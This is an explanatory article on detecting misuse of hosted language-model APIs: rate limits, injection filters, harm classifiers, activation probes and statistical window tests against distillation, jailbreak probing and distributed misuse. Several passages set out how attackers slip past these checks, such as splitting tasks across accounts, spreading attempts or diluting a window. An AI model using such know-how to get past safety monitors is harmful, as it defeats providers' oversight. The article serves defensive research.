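# Monitoring AI model APIs for new kinds of query patterns, and why gateway checks miss them

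## What an API gateway sees and what makes a query pattern novel

Companies that develop large language models sell access to them through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to the company's servers and gets the model's reply. Every request passes through an API gateway, the server that checks the sender's key, applies limits and writes logs. API monitoring means watching this traffic for misuse. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, a short reference entry, defines it as tracking request patterns, inputs and the pace of use to detect anomalies.

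Gateways commonly rely on two checks. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens that one key or account may use in a given time. A signature is a stored phrase, rule or example that describes a known attack, and the gateway matches new requests against it. Some misuse passes both checks because each request is small and harmlessly worded, and the purpose of the misuse becomes clear only when someone looks at many requests together.

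### What a request carries

A request is a block of text with a few labels attached. Anthropic's *API overview*, the documentation for its Claude models, lists the labels: a secret key or a short-lived token in its place, the version of the API, and, for some keys, the identifier of a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. The body holds the prompt and the name of the model. Anthropic accepts up to 128 megabytes in one message request, so a prompt can be anything from a one-line question to a large collection of documents.

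The gateway matches the key to an organisation and compares that organisation's recent use with its limits. Anthropic limits requests per minute, tokens per minute (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and monthly spending. If the request passes, the gateway forwards it to the model and returns the output with a unique request ID. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes a similar arrangement, in which the response also includes the processing time and the number of requests and tokens the customer has left.

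A gateway cannot count the tokens in an answer until the model has generated it, so several requests running at once can briefly push a customer over the token cap. Microsoft warns users of its own gateway about this.

The resulting log entry can include the API key and account, the network address, the time, the model, and the number of input and output tokens. It may also include the text of the prompt and output. Without that text, an analyst can tell how much someone used a model but not what they used it for.

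A provider can also run a request classifier, a trained model that labels one request or conversation as harmful or harmless. Anthropic uses two in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, and the second, which is slower and more accurate, checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. This works much better than matching against a list of phrases, but it still covers only one exchange at a time. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, calls a single transaction "almost information-free in isolation". A prompt that trips a safety filter may come from a curious researcher, a typo, or someone making the first of many attempts to get past the filter.

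### Three places to watch from

A company that builds a product on a hosted model can route its traffic through its own gateway, such as Microsoft's Azure API Management. According to Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for LLM APIs*, the gateway logs token counts and the model's name for each request, and logs prompts and outputs only if an administrator turns that on. The administrator can cap tokens by subscription key, network address, or any other identifier the company defines, such as one for each employee or end user. Only the gateway offers this much detail by default, because the provider sees only the company's key. But the company sees only its own traffic, so if an attacker spreads a campaign across keys stolen from forty companies, each company sees only a small amount of unremarkable use.

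The model provider, by contrast, can compare all of its direct customers at its own gateway, so it can notice when seemingly unrelated accounts send similar prompts. But it cannot see whether a key serves one engineer, an app with a million users, or a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed illicit traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

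Providers also limit their own monitoring when they sign "zero data retention" agreements, under which they do not store a customer's prompts and outputs. The gateway still handles each request, but by the next day there is no text left to compare with new requests. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models in June 2026, with exceptions for eligible organisations. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a retention period of 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

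The third place is a cloud platform between customer and provider. Who monitors queries there depends on who operates the service. Anthropic runs some of the cloud versions of Claude, such as the one in Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Amazon Bedrock, a platform with models from several developers. For the Claude models on Bedrock that require review, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may read them. AWS's *Data retention* states that the model provider does not receive them. An older setting, which InfoQ (2026) described when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, let customers permit sharing with the provider, but AWS now labels it legacy and shares nothing under it.

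The amount of traffic AWS retains varies by model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it retains all traffic for automated analysis. For most OpenAI models, it retains only traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A campaign using a novel query pattern would therefore leave no retained traffic on those models if no classifier flagged any of its requests. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, AWS retains nothing, whatever the customer's setting.

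The provider may know its model best but see none of the text that reaches it through Bedrock. AWS sees that text but cannot see the same actor's accounts elsewhere. An attacker who uses the direct API and two clouds therefore leaves a partial record with each of three companies.

### Novel query patterns

A novel query pattern is a set or sequence of requests that matches no known rule and whose purpose is clear mainly when the requests are viewed together. A well-known attack phrase sent a thousand times isn't novel, because a signature catches it on the first try. A new trick that works in a single prompt doesn't qualify either, because that prompt contains all the information a good request classifier needs to judge it. The difficult traffic meets both conditions and comes in three main kinds.

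**Mass collection of outputs.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief, separates authorised from adversarial uses of the technique. Distillation becomes illicit when it breaks the provider's terms. Anthropic published an example prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. Nobody would block that prompt on its own, but when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability, the purpose is clear. Anthropic attributed such campaigns to three AI laboratories in February 2026, and the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have since issued a joint advisory on them.

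In **distributed misuse**, someone splits one harmful task across sessions or accounts so that each part looks harmless, and the parts can resemble a programmer's or system administrator's ordinary work. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its classifiers detect only by looking across many requests. Distributed misuse is probably harder to find by counting than the collection of training data, which takes volume and repetition. A divided task might consist of a dozen dissimilar requests, connected only by the harmful task they carry out together.

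**Repeated probing of a safeguard** means trying many inputs and noting which ones get through. In best-of-N jailbreaking, one automated form, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Most of them fail, so refusals build up within a session. Lee points to this build-up and to the regular timing of automated requests as signals that no single request contains. Spreading the attempts over several accounts weakens both signals.

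Lee lists eight types of attack that can occur in a single session. They include token flooding and stolen keys, for which a gateway has older remedies such as rate limits and key revocation. Lee adds a ninth type, a coordinated campaign that combines several attacks, but excludes it from the detector's task because the detector scores one session at a time and cannot represent a property of a group.

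Harmless users produce novel patterns too. Hundreds of students may paste in the same exercises when homework is due, and a business may run one prompt template from several accounts. Khilar (2026) gives both examples in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, and argues that a provider can spot an extraction campaign only when it looks odder than the oddest group of harmless users that week. A novel pattern is a reason to look closer, but a provider that treats it as proof of extraction will ban harmless users such as these students.

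### Baselines, embeddings and false alarms

With no signature to match, a detector has to compare new traffic with a record of normal use, called the baseline. This method, anomaly detection, flags traffic that departs from the baseline and needs no example of the attack. Khilar built a baseline from a public log of about a million chat turns, which were consumer conversations rather than API traffic, and compared each week's accounts with the previous four weeks. The comparison had to move forward each week because alarm thresholds set once, on early weeks, produced alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack, instead of the intended 1%.

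To compare texts by meaning, a detector must first convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two requests for help with a quadratic equation will be close together even if they share hardly a word, and a request for a sonnet will be far from both. The detector can then test a traffic window, a batch of requests from one or many accounts, as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whether an incoming window departs from harmless traffic and does not try to pick out a single abnormal query.

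Two figures describe how well any such detector does. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags by mistake. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, which is the low end of the range that Lee assumes for a commercial platform, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests:

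| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 (right alarm) | 10 (missed attack) |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 (wrong alarm) | 989,901 (rightly ignored) |

Even at those respectable rates, only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right. This share, called the detector's precision, is less than 1%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in every 11,000 harmless requests.

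A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the detector counts. A rate of 1% of requests would overwhelm a busy provider with false alarms, while 1% of weekly traffic windows, which is Khilar's target, would produce one in about two years. Rates that low are hard to confirm. Khilar's tests produced no false alarms on 960 harmless windows, but those windows came from only 24 different weeks, and windows from the same week are not independent evidence. The result shows only that the true rate is below about 12%.

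In real traffic, nobody can fill in the cell for missed attacks, because a provider knows only about the attacks that it caught or that someone reported. Lee found no public dataset of labelled attacks on language models and thinks providers have good reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how much got through, create legal exposure, and show attackers which behaviour sets off an alarm. Lee therefore simulated the traffic of an imaginary AI company. Measured against the true labels, the detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Measured against the late and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would have, the same detector scored 0.313. The 0.993 deserves little weight because simulated attacks are a weak guide to real ones. The gap between the two scores is more useful, since it comes from the labels alone. A trustworthy recall figure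 requires planted attacks, which both Lee and Khilar used.

### What a model launch changes

A newly released model has no traffic history, so any baseline has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from its predecessor. The predecessor's traffic is an imperfect guide because the new model can do things that the old one could not. These new abilities allow uses, good and bad, that no one has yet described in a signature. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the systems that the company regards as a substantial step up in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and requires safeguards for them that work over a retained window of usage.

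Ordinary users and attackers both change their behaviour when a new model is released. Developers will probably rerun their tests, move existing work to the new model, and retry tasks that used to fail. One distillation campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Telling the two groups apart may be especially hard in the week of a release. When Khilar had small groups of harmless accounts work through a standard set of school mathematics problems, as a customer comparing models might, the monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation.

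Providers and researchers disagree about whether to look for attacks in single requests, windows of traffic, connections between sessions and accounts, or stored logs. Some would rather restrict access and outputs so that less depends on detection. They also disagree about when to act. A provider that blocks in real time acts on little evidence and will sometimes cut off a paying customer who was only running tests. Waiting for a review gives the provider better evidence, but by then the attacker already has the outputs.

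## The case for rate limits and request filters

Rate limits and request filters work from the first minute after a model's release, because neither needs a baseline. The provider sets a rate limit in advance, and a filter compares each request with known kinds of misuse. Both can act before the model's answer reaches the customer, while a method that has to gather evidence across many requests will let some answers through first.

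Rate limits are also predictable, and enforcing one takes the gateway only a few arithmetic operations per request. A customer who exceeds it gets an error message that identifies the limit and usually includes a waiting time, so an honest customer can fix the problem in minutes.

Limits also cap the harm that one stolen key can do, even if nobody notices the theft. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the entry-level Start tier can spend at most $500 a month and can set a lower cap. The protection is weaker for large customers because the cap on the Scale tier is $200,000. New customers may have lower limits than the standard ones until they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as a measure against fraud and abuse.

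### How a token bucket works

Anthropic and AWS both enforce their limits with the token bucket algorithm. Here, a token is a permit to send a request, not a word fragment that a model reads. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B permits. The gateway adds permits at a steady rate of r per second and discards any that do not fit. When a request arrives, the gateway removes one permit and forwards the request. If the bucket is empty, the gateway rejects the request and the customer has to try again later.

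Suppose a bucket holds up to 10 permits and gains one per second. If a program that has been idle sends 15 requests at once, the first 10 pass and the other five fail. Three seconds later the bucket holds three permits, so three more requests can pass. However the program times its requests, the gateway cannot admit more than 70 in the first minute, because the bucket starts with 10 permits and gains 60.

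In general, the number of requests A(t) that one account can get through in t seconds obeys this bound:

A(t) ≤ B + rt

The bucket starts with at most B permits and gains at most rt more in time t. Each admitted request uses one permit, so the gateway admits at most B + rt requests in that time. B limits the size of a burst, but it hardly matters over a long period, when the account's average rate cannot stay above r. The gateway needs to store only two numbers for each account, the permits left and the time of the last update.

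*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, describes a more general version in which a packet of size S needs S permits. A gateway can use this version to limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests, by requiring more permits for a long prompt than for a short one.

The bound is exact only if the gateway keeps a perfect count. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes the service's limits as targets, not guaranteed ceilings. A small overrun matters little for security. The bigger problem is that the bound applies to each account separately, so someone with N accounts has N buckets and can get up to N(B + rt) requests through in the same time.

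### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 667 per account in total. Its standard limit for a Start-tier customer using Claude Opus 5.5 is currently 4,000 requests a minute, so one account could send 667 requests in about ten seconds.

The output limit would slow it down. Anthropic allows such a customer 400,000 output tokens a minute, so 667 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 100 seconds. The $500 monthly cap would leave 75 cents for each exchange. The accounts in the campaigns may have faced lower limits. But 667 exchanges over 30 days come to only about 22 a day, and few businesses could work under a daily limit that low.

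The average conceals differences between the three laboratories' campaigns, which ranged from 150,000 exchanges to 13 million. Moonshot AI's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts averaged at least 3,400 each, about five times the overall figure. Even 3,400 requests would take less than a minute at the request limit. The average also doesn't show how requests were spread over time. One account might have sent all of its requests in a night, while another sent a few a day for months.

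If a provider tightened its limits, ordinary customers would hit them long before the campaign did. Anthropic lets even a Start-tier customer submit 100,000 requests in a single batch, which suits jobs such as labelling many documents. Halving every limit would not affect an account that uses a small fraction of its allowance, and anyone it did constrain could open twice as many accounts.

Providers set rate limits partly to manage load, and a rule that suits this purpose can make the limits less effective against misuse. When many requests begin with the same long text, Anthropic can store the model's work on that text, and it does not count the stored tokens towards the input limit because they take little compute to process. But Anthropic also lists highly repetitive prompts among the hallmarks of distillation.

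A rate limit still makes a large campaign harder to run, because the attacker has to open and maintain thousands of accounts instead of collecting all 16 million answers through one. Each account leaves sign-up and payment records that an investigator can compare.

### Matching requests to known attacks

Unlike a rate limit, a filter checks the content of a request. Many gateway filters look for prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. The text can come from the user or, in indirect injection, from an email, web page or other document that the model reads during a task.

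The simplest filters use text rules, which are lists of keywords and patterns. A rule might match phrases that tell the model to ignore its instructions. Rules run quickly, and an administrator can see which one blocked a request.

The gateway can also run a similarity search, which compares the embedding of each new request with stored embeddings of known attacks. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The gateway blocks a request if its similarity to the nearest stored attack exceeds a chosen threshold. This can catch a reworded version of a known attack, but an attack built on a new idea may not be close to any stored one.

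The third technique is a small detector that is trained on thousands of labelled prompts and gives each new prompt a score. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. In principle, such a detector can recognise attacks that don't closely resemble any of its training examples.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a basic set of text rules. They wrote patterns for four categories, including attempts to override instructions or extract hidden ones, and fixed the rules before the test. The rules caught 3.5% of the attacks. They flagged none of the ordinary harmless prompts, but they flagged 337 (22.9%) of the 1,472 harmless prompts chosen for their resemblance to attacks. Harmless text such as a security manual can trigger the rules because it uses many of the same words as the attacks it describes.

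Shire and Kim meant their rules as a lower bound. A commercial product with a large, regularly updated set of rules would presumably catch more, but it would still depend on wording that somebody had already seen.

### Tests with unfamiliar attacks

Trained detectors do far better than rules when the test data resembles the training data. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts. The best, built on the language model DeBERTa, scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

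The researchers then tried prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts from each field. A detector built on DistilBERT, a smaller model, had scored 0.983 on the ordinary test but caught only 43.5% of the attacks phrased in programming vocabulary. In law it caught 99% of the attacks but flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts, though that share varied widely between training runs. The simplest detector, which uses only the frequency of words and word pairs, caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, so a more sophisticated detector is not always safer on unfamiliar text.

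Public attack datasets also have recognisable styles, so a detector can score well by learning those styles. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates the usual results. He gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, trained a detector on all but one of the datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset in turn.

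Fomin's detectors were linear probes, small classifiers that work from a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text. He reported the area under the curve, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For a probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they did not. The probe therefore ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly in the first case and one in 11 in the second. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

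The drop was also uneven. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Recall on one set of indirect injections was 98.9% with the Llama model and zero with a small Qwen model. A provider can therefore learn little from a good average about how its detector will handle a new attack.

Fomin's explanation is that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset did so with 96.6% accuracy. Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these is enough to label the prompt correctly. He does not claim to have proved that these shortcuts cause the drop, since removing 14 of them hardly changed the result. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

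Fomin also tested two off-the-shelf injection detectors. ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim had measured 86% recall for ProtectAI's detector on their own test set. The difference from Fomin's 8% probably comes from the choice of attacks, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without a description of the attacks tested.

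Neither evaluation included a search through stored attacks. The closest was a method from Fomin that uses statistical distance and needs no training. It was 5.8 points less accurate than the trained probe on unseen datasets.

More encouragingly, *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that its detector stays accurate on benchmarks it was not trained on, although one of those tests used only 100 sampled examples. The detector uses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model links each part of a text to the others, so a gateway without access to the model's internals could not run it.

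Adjusting a detector's threshold does not remove the false alarms either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on their three trained detectors. No detector kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest rate the best detector reached at that F1 averaged 22.6%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms. But a provider with many customers in computer security would receive prompts like these every day.

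### Requests with no injection in them

A request that collects training data contains no prompt injection. The sender owns the account and writes the instructions, so there are no instructions to override. Some of the prompts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to grade work against a rubric, and others asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A teacher or a software developer might ask for the same things.

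A text rule that blocked such requests, or a store of known attacks that included them, would mostly block these ordinary users. Anthropic has built classifiers for distillation, including one for prompts that elicit reasoning, but it thinks the pattern across requests is what separates distillation from normal use.

### Classifiers that judge harm

An injection detector measures how much a prompt resembles an attack, while a request classifier judges whether the exchange gives someone harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. New wording is less of a problem for a classifier that also reads the answer, because the answer must still contain, in some form, the information the person wants.

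Sharma and colleagues described an early system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added about 23% to computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that these refusals and the added computation made the system hard to deploy, and they set out to improve on it.

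They first switched to a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. It checks the answer in batches as the model generates it and can stop the model partway through. This classifier found more attacks but cost 50% more than the older design.

The second change introduced the two-step screening described earlier. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much to run as the accurate one and sends it about 10% of exchanges. For every 100 exchanges, the provider pays for 100 cheap checks and 10 expensive ones, which together cost about as much as 43 expensive checks. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one only triggers a second check. Combined with more efficient models, this arrangement cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

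Finally, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. The protected model already computes activations for every token, so the probe only has to multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activations, w is the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate small language model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

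A probe that scores every token is awkward to train because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that paragraph too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

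In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. The combination is more accurate than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

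| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (older design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then accurate classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

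The most impressive result is the drop in compute. Cunningham and colleagues report it only relative to their earlier classifiers, but if the older design added about 23% to the compute needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1%.

The other two columns show smaller gains than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but Anthropic's later version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The vulnerability counts are also small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would reduce that to one or none about 12% of the time. Paid testers may also miss what a more determined attacker would find. Experts outside the paid programme defeated the system with two classifiers on every question,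 although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, at most 100 of those refusals are correct and at least 400 block harmless requests. Requests for help with such weapons are probably much rarer than that, so the share of mistaken refusals may be higher. But a provider can tolerate 400 mistakes in a million requests far more easily than the roughly 10,000 that a 1% false positive rate would produce.

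### A harder case: cyber misuse

Requests for help with a cyberattack are harder to classify because they often resemble the everyday work of cybersecurity defenders. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect such requests in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to do the same job.

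A prompt to Gemini can run to about a million tokens. The simplest probe averages its scores over the entire prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long document hardly affects the result. That probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which missed 3%.

They ranked the methods by a weighted error across nine test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are so rare. The chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier and 3.71% for the cheaper Flash Lite. The probe cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. Using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain gave a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the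 margins of uncertainty overlap. Google used these findings when it put probes into its live Gemini services.

With that weighting, a low overall error can still go with many missed attacks:

| Test set | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks developed over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
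| Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They consider that problem extremely hard and perhaps impossible to solve.

Probes also need access to a model's activations, so only an organisation that runs the model can use them. This limits the strongest classifiers to providers and some cloud platforms. Customers who buy access to a hosted model have to rely on filters that read text, so their own gateways depend more on the injection detectors that performed so unevenly on unfamiliar attacks.

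### What a single request leaves out

The detectors that Shire and Kim tested are stateless. Each returns a verdict on one text and stores nothing between requests, so the ten-thousandth copy of a prompt gets the same verdict as the first, no matter who sends it.

Suppose each prompt in a distillation campaign looks just like the prompts of paying customers who analyse data. A stateless filter will then flag the same share of both groups' prompts at any threshold. To catch half of the campaign's prompts, the provider would have to block half of the analysts' requests. A larger classifier or more training data would not help, because nothing in the text of a single prompt distinguishes the two groups.

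Repeated probing exploits the same lack of memory. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the outcomes are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). The real chance is probably lower, because variations on one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A rate limit slows the attempts. The blocked attempts are good evidence of what the person is trying to do, but a stateless filter discards it each time.

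Distributed misuse is hard to detect even for a classifier that reads whole conversations. The classifier can follow a task that becomes harmful over several turns, but if someone divides the task between accounts, it has to judge each part without the rest. One account might ask for help with a login script and another for a way to compress a large folder. Each request is reasonable on its own, and blocking it would be a mistake.

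## The case for statistical tests on groups of requests

A batch of requests can be unusual even when every request in it is ordinary. Suppose 2% of the prompts a model receives ask it to grade an essay against a rubric, and one day the share rises to 12%. Anyone who compares that day's traffic with an ordinary day's will easily see the change.

Supporters of this approach test a whole window of traffic at once against a baseline of harmless traffic. Rewording a prompt often defeats a signature, but it has little effect on a test that measures the overall mix of meanings in the window.

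### An early version for image models

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tried to detect model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. They worked with two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs.

Attackers at the time usually had few real images, so they made more by altering the ones they had, often by a fixed amount at each step. As a result, many of their queries were nearly the same distance from an earlier query. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary client's images to roughly follow a normal distribution.

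PRADA checks each client separately. It measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares each one only with a selection of earlier images that are reasonably far apart. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the extreme values and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the distances depart from a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic drops below a chosen threshold.

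On the digit classifier, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and raised no false alarms. It needed 5,560 queries to catch a third attack, which began with thousands of random images, but that attack was also slow to produce a useful copy of the classifier.

Attacks were harder to detect on the traffic signs. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, PRADA missed one of the four attacks because that attack's large alterations happened to match the natural spread of the images. A stricter threshold caught all four with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but that rate excludes one harmless client, a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. The car's near-identical pictures set off many false alarms.

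PRADA compares each client's queries only with one another, so it needs no record of what other clients send, though somebody still has to set the threshold using harmless queries. But an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the queries over enough clients, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledged.

PRADA also depends on attackers making their own images. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, simulated an attack that sent ready-made pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, and found PRADA insensitive to such attacks. This is a serious weakness when protecting language models, because anyone trying to distil one has an almost unlimited supply of natural text.

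In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong tested PRADA's original method on text. It flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, which is about as good as random guessing.

The monitor in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) measured how far each user's images departed from normal data, starting once the user had sent 100 queries. Harmless users scored low even when they sent kinds of images that were absent from the monitor's training data. The monitor used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is also the basis of Liu, Guo and Dong's detector for language models.

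### How the MMD test works

The provider starts with a collection of harmless queries and converts each one into an embedding. Liu and colleagues used a small public embedding model. They kept 80% of the harmless queries as the baseline and set aside the other 20% to measure false alarms. The detector then groups new queries into windows, normally of 1,500, and embeds each query the same way.

To compare two embeddings a and b, the detector uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity:

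k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when the two embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues based σ on the typical distance between harmless queries. They averaged four versions of the kernel, with σ at half, one, two and four times that value, so that the result would not depend on a single choice of σ.

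The detector takes a batch X of m queries from the baseline and a window Y of n new queries, and estimates the squared MMD:

MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This is the average similarity within the baseline batch, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. The first two averages exclude comparisons of a query with itself.

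If the window contains the same kind of traffic as the baseline, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero, or slightly negative by chance. Suppose instead that the average similarity is 0.40 within the baseline batch, 0.50 within the window and 0.38 between them. The squared MMD is then 0.40 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.14. The score is high because the new queries resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic.

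One baseline batch might be odd by chance, so the detector compares the window with 20 randomly chosen batches and averages the results.

The provider also needs a threshold. Because it has no attacks to set one with, it compares batches of harmless traffic with each other. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of batches from the baseline, calculated the squared MMD of each pair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so a window triggers an alarm if its score is higher than 95% of the scores for harmless pairs.

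A 95th-percentile threshold should give a false positive rate of 5%, but the measured rate was 0.3%, probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues compared each window with one baseline batch, the false positive rate was 5.3%. With five batches, it fell to 0.3%.

The test needs little computing time. It took about 1.3 seconds per window when timed with the embedding step included. At that speed, a million requests, which fill 667 windows, would take about 15 minutes. The test needs only the text of the queries, so a company could run it at its own gateway in front of somebody else's model.

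### Why dilution hides an attack

An attacker's queries often share a window with harmless ones, which weakens the signal faster than one might expect. The reason follows from a result in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the standard reference on MMD. The kernel in effect maps each query to a point in a high-dimensional space. The mean embedding of one kind of traffic is the average of all its points, and the squared MMD between two kinds is the squared distance between their mean embeddings.

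Let μ_H be the mean embedding of harmless traffic and μ_A that of the attack. If a fraction e of the window is hostile, the window's mean embedding is a weighted average of the two:

μ_W = (1 − e)μ_H + eμ_A

Subtracting μ_H from both sides gives the window's shift away from normal traffic:

μ_W − μ_H = e(μ_A − μ_H)

The length of this shift is proportional to e. The squared MMD is the square of that length, so it is proportional to e²:

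MMD²(window, harmless) = e² × MMD²(attack, harmless)

This equation describes the population value, which is what the estimate would settle on with unlimited traffic. Here is how much of the signal survives:

| Hostile share of the window | Squared MMD, compared with a window of attack queries only |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1/4 |
| 25% | 1/16 |
| 10% | 1/100 |
| 5% | 1/400 |

Halving the hostile share from 10% to 5% therefore removes three-quarters of the remaining signal.

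The detector also has to distinguish this signal from chance variation. Gretton and colleagues show that when both batches come from the same source, the estimate varies around zero by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. The strength of the signal relative to this variation is therefore proportional to:

e² × n × MMD²(attack, harmless)

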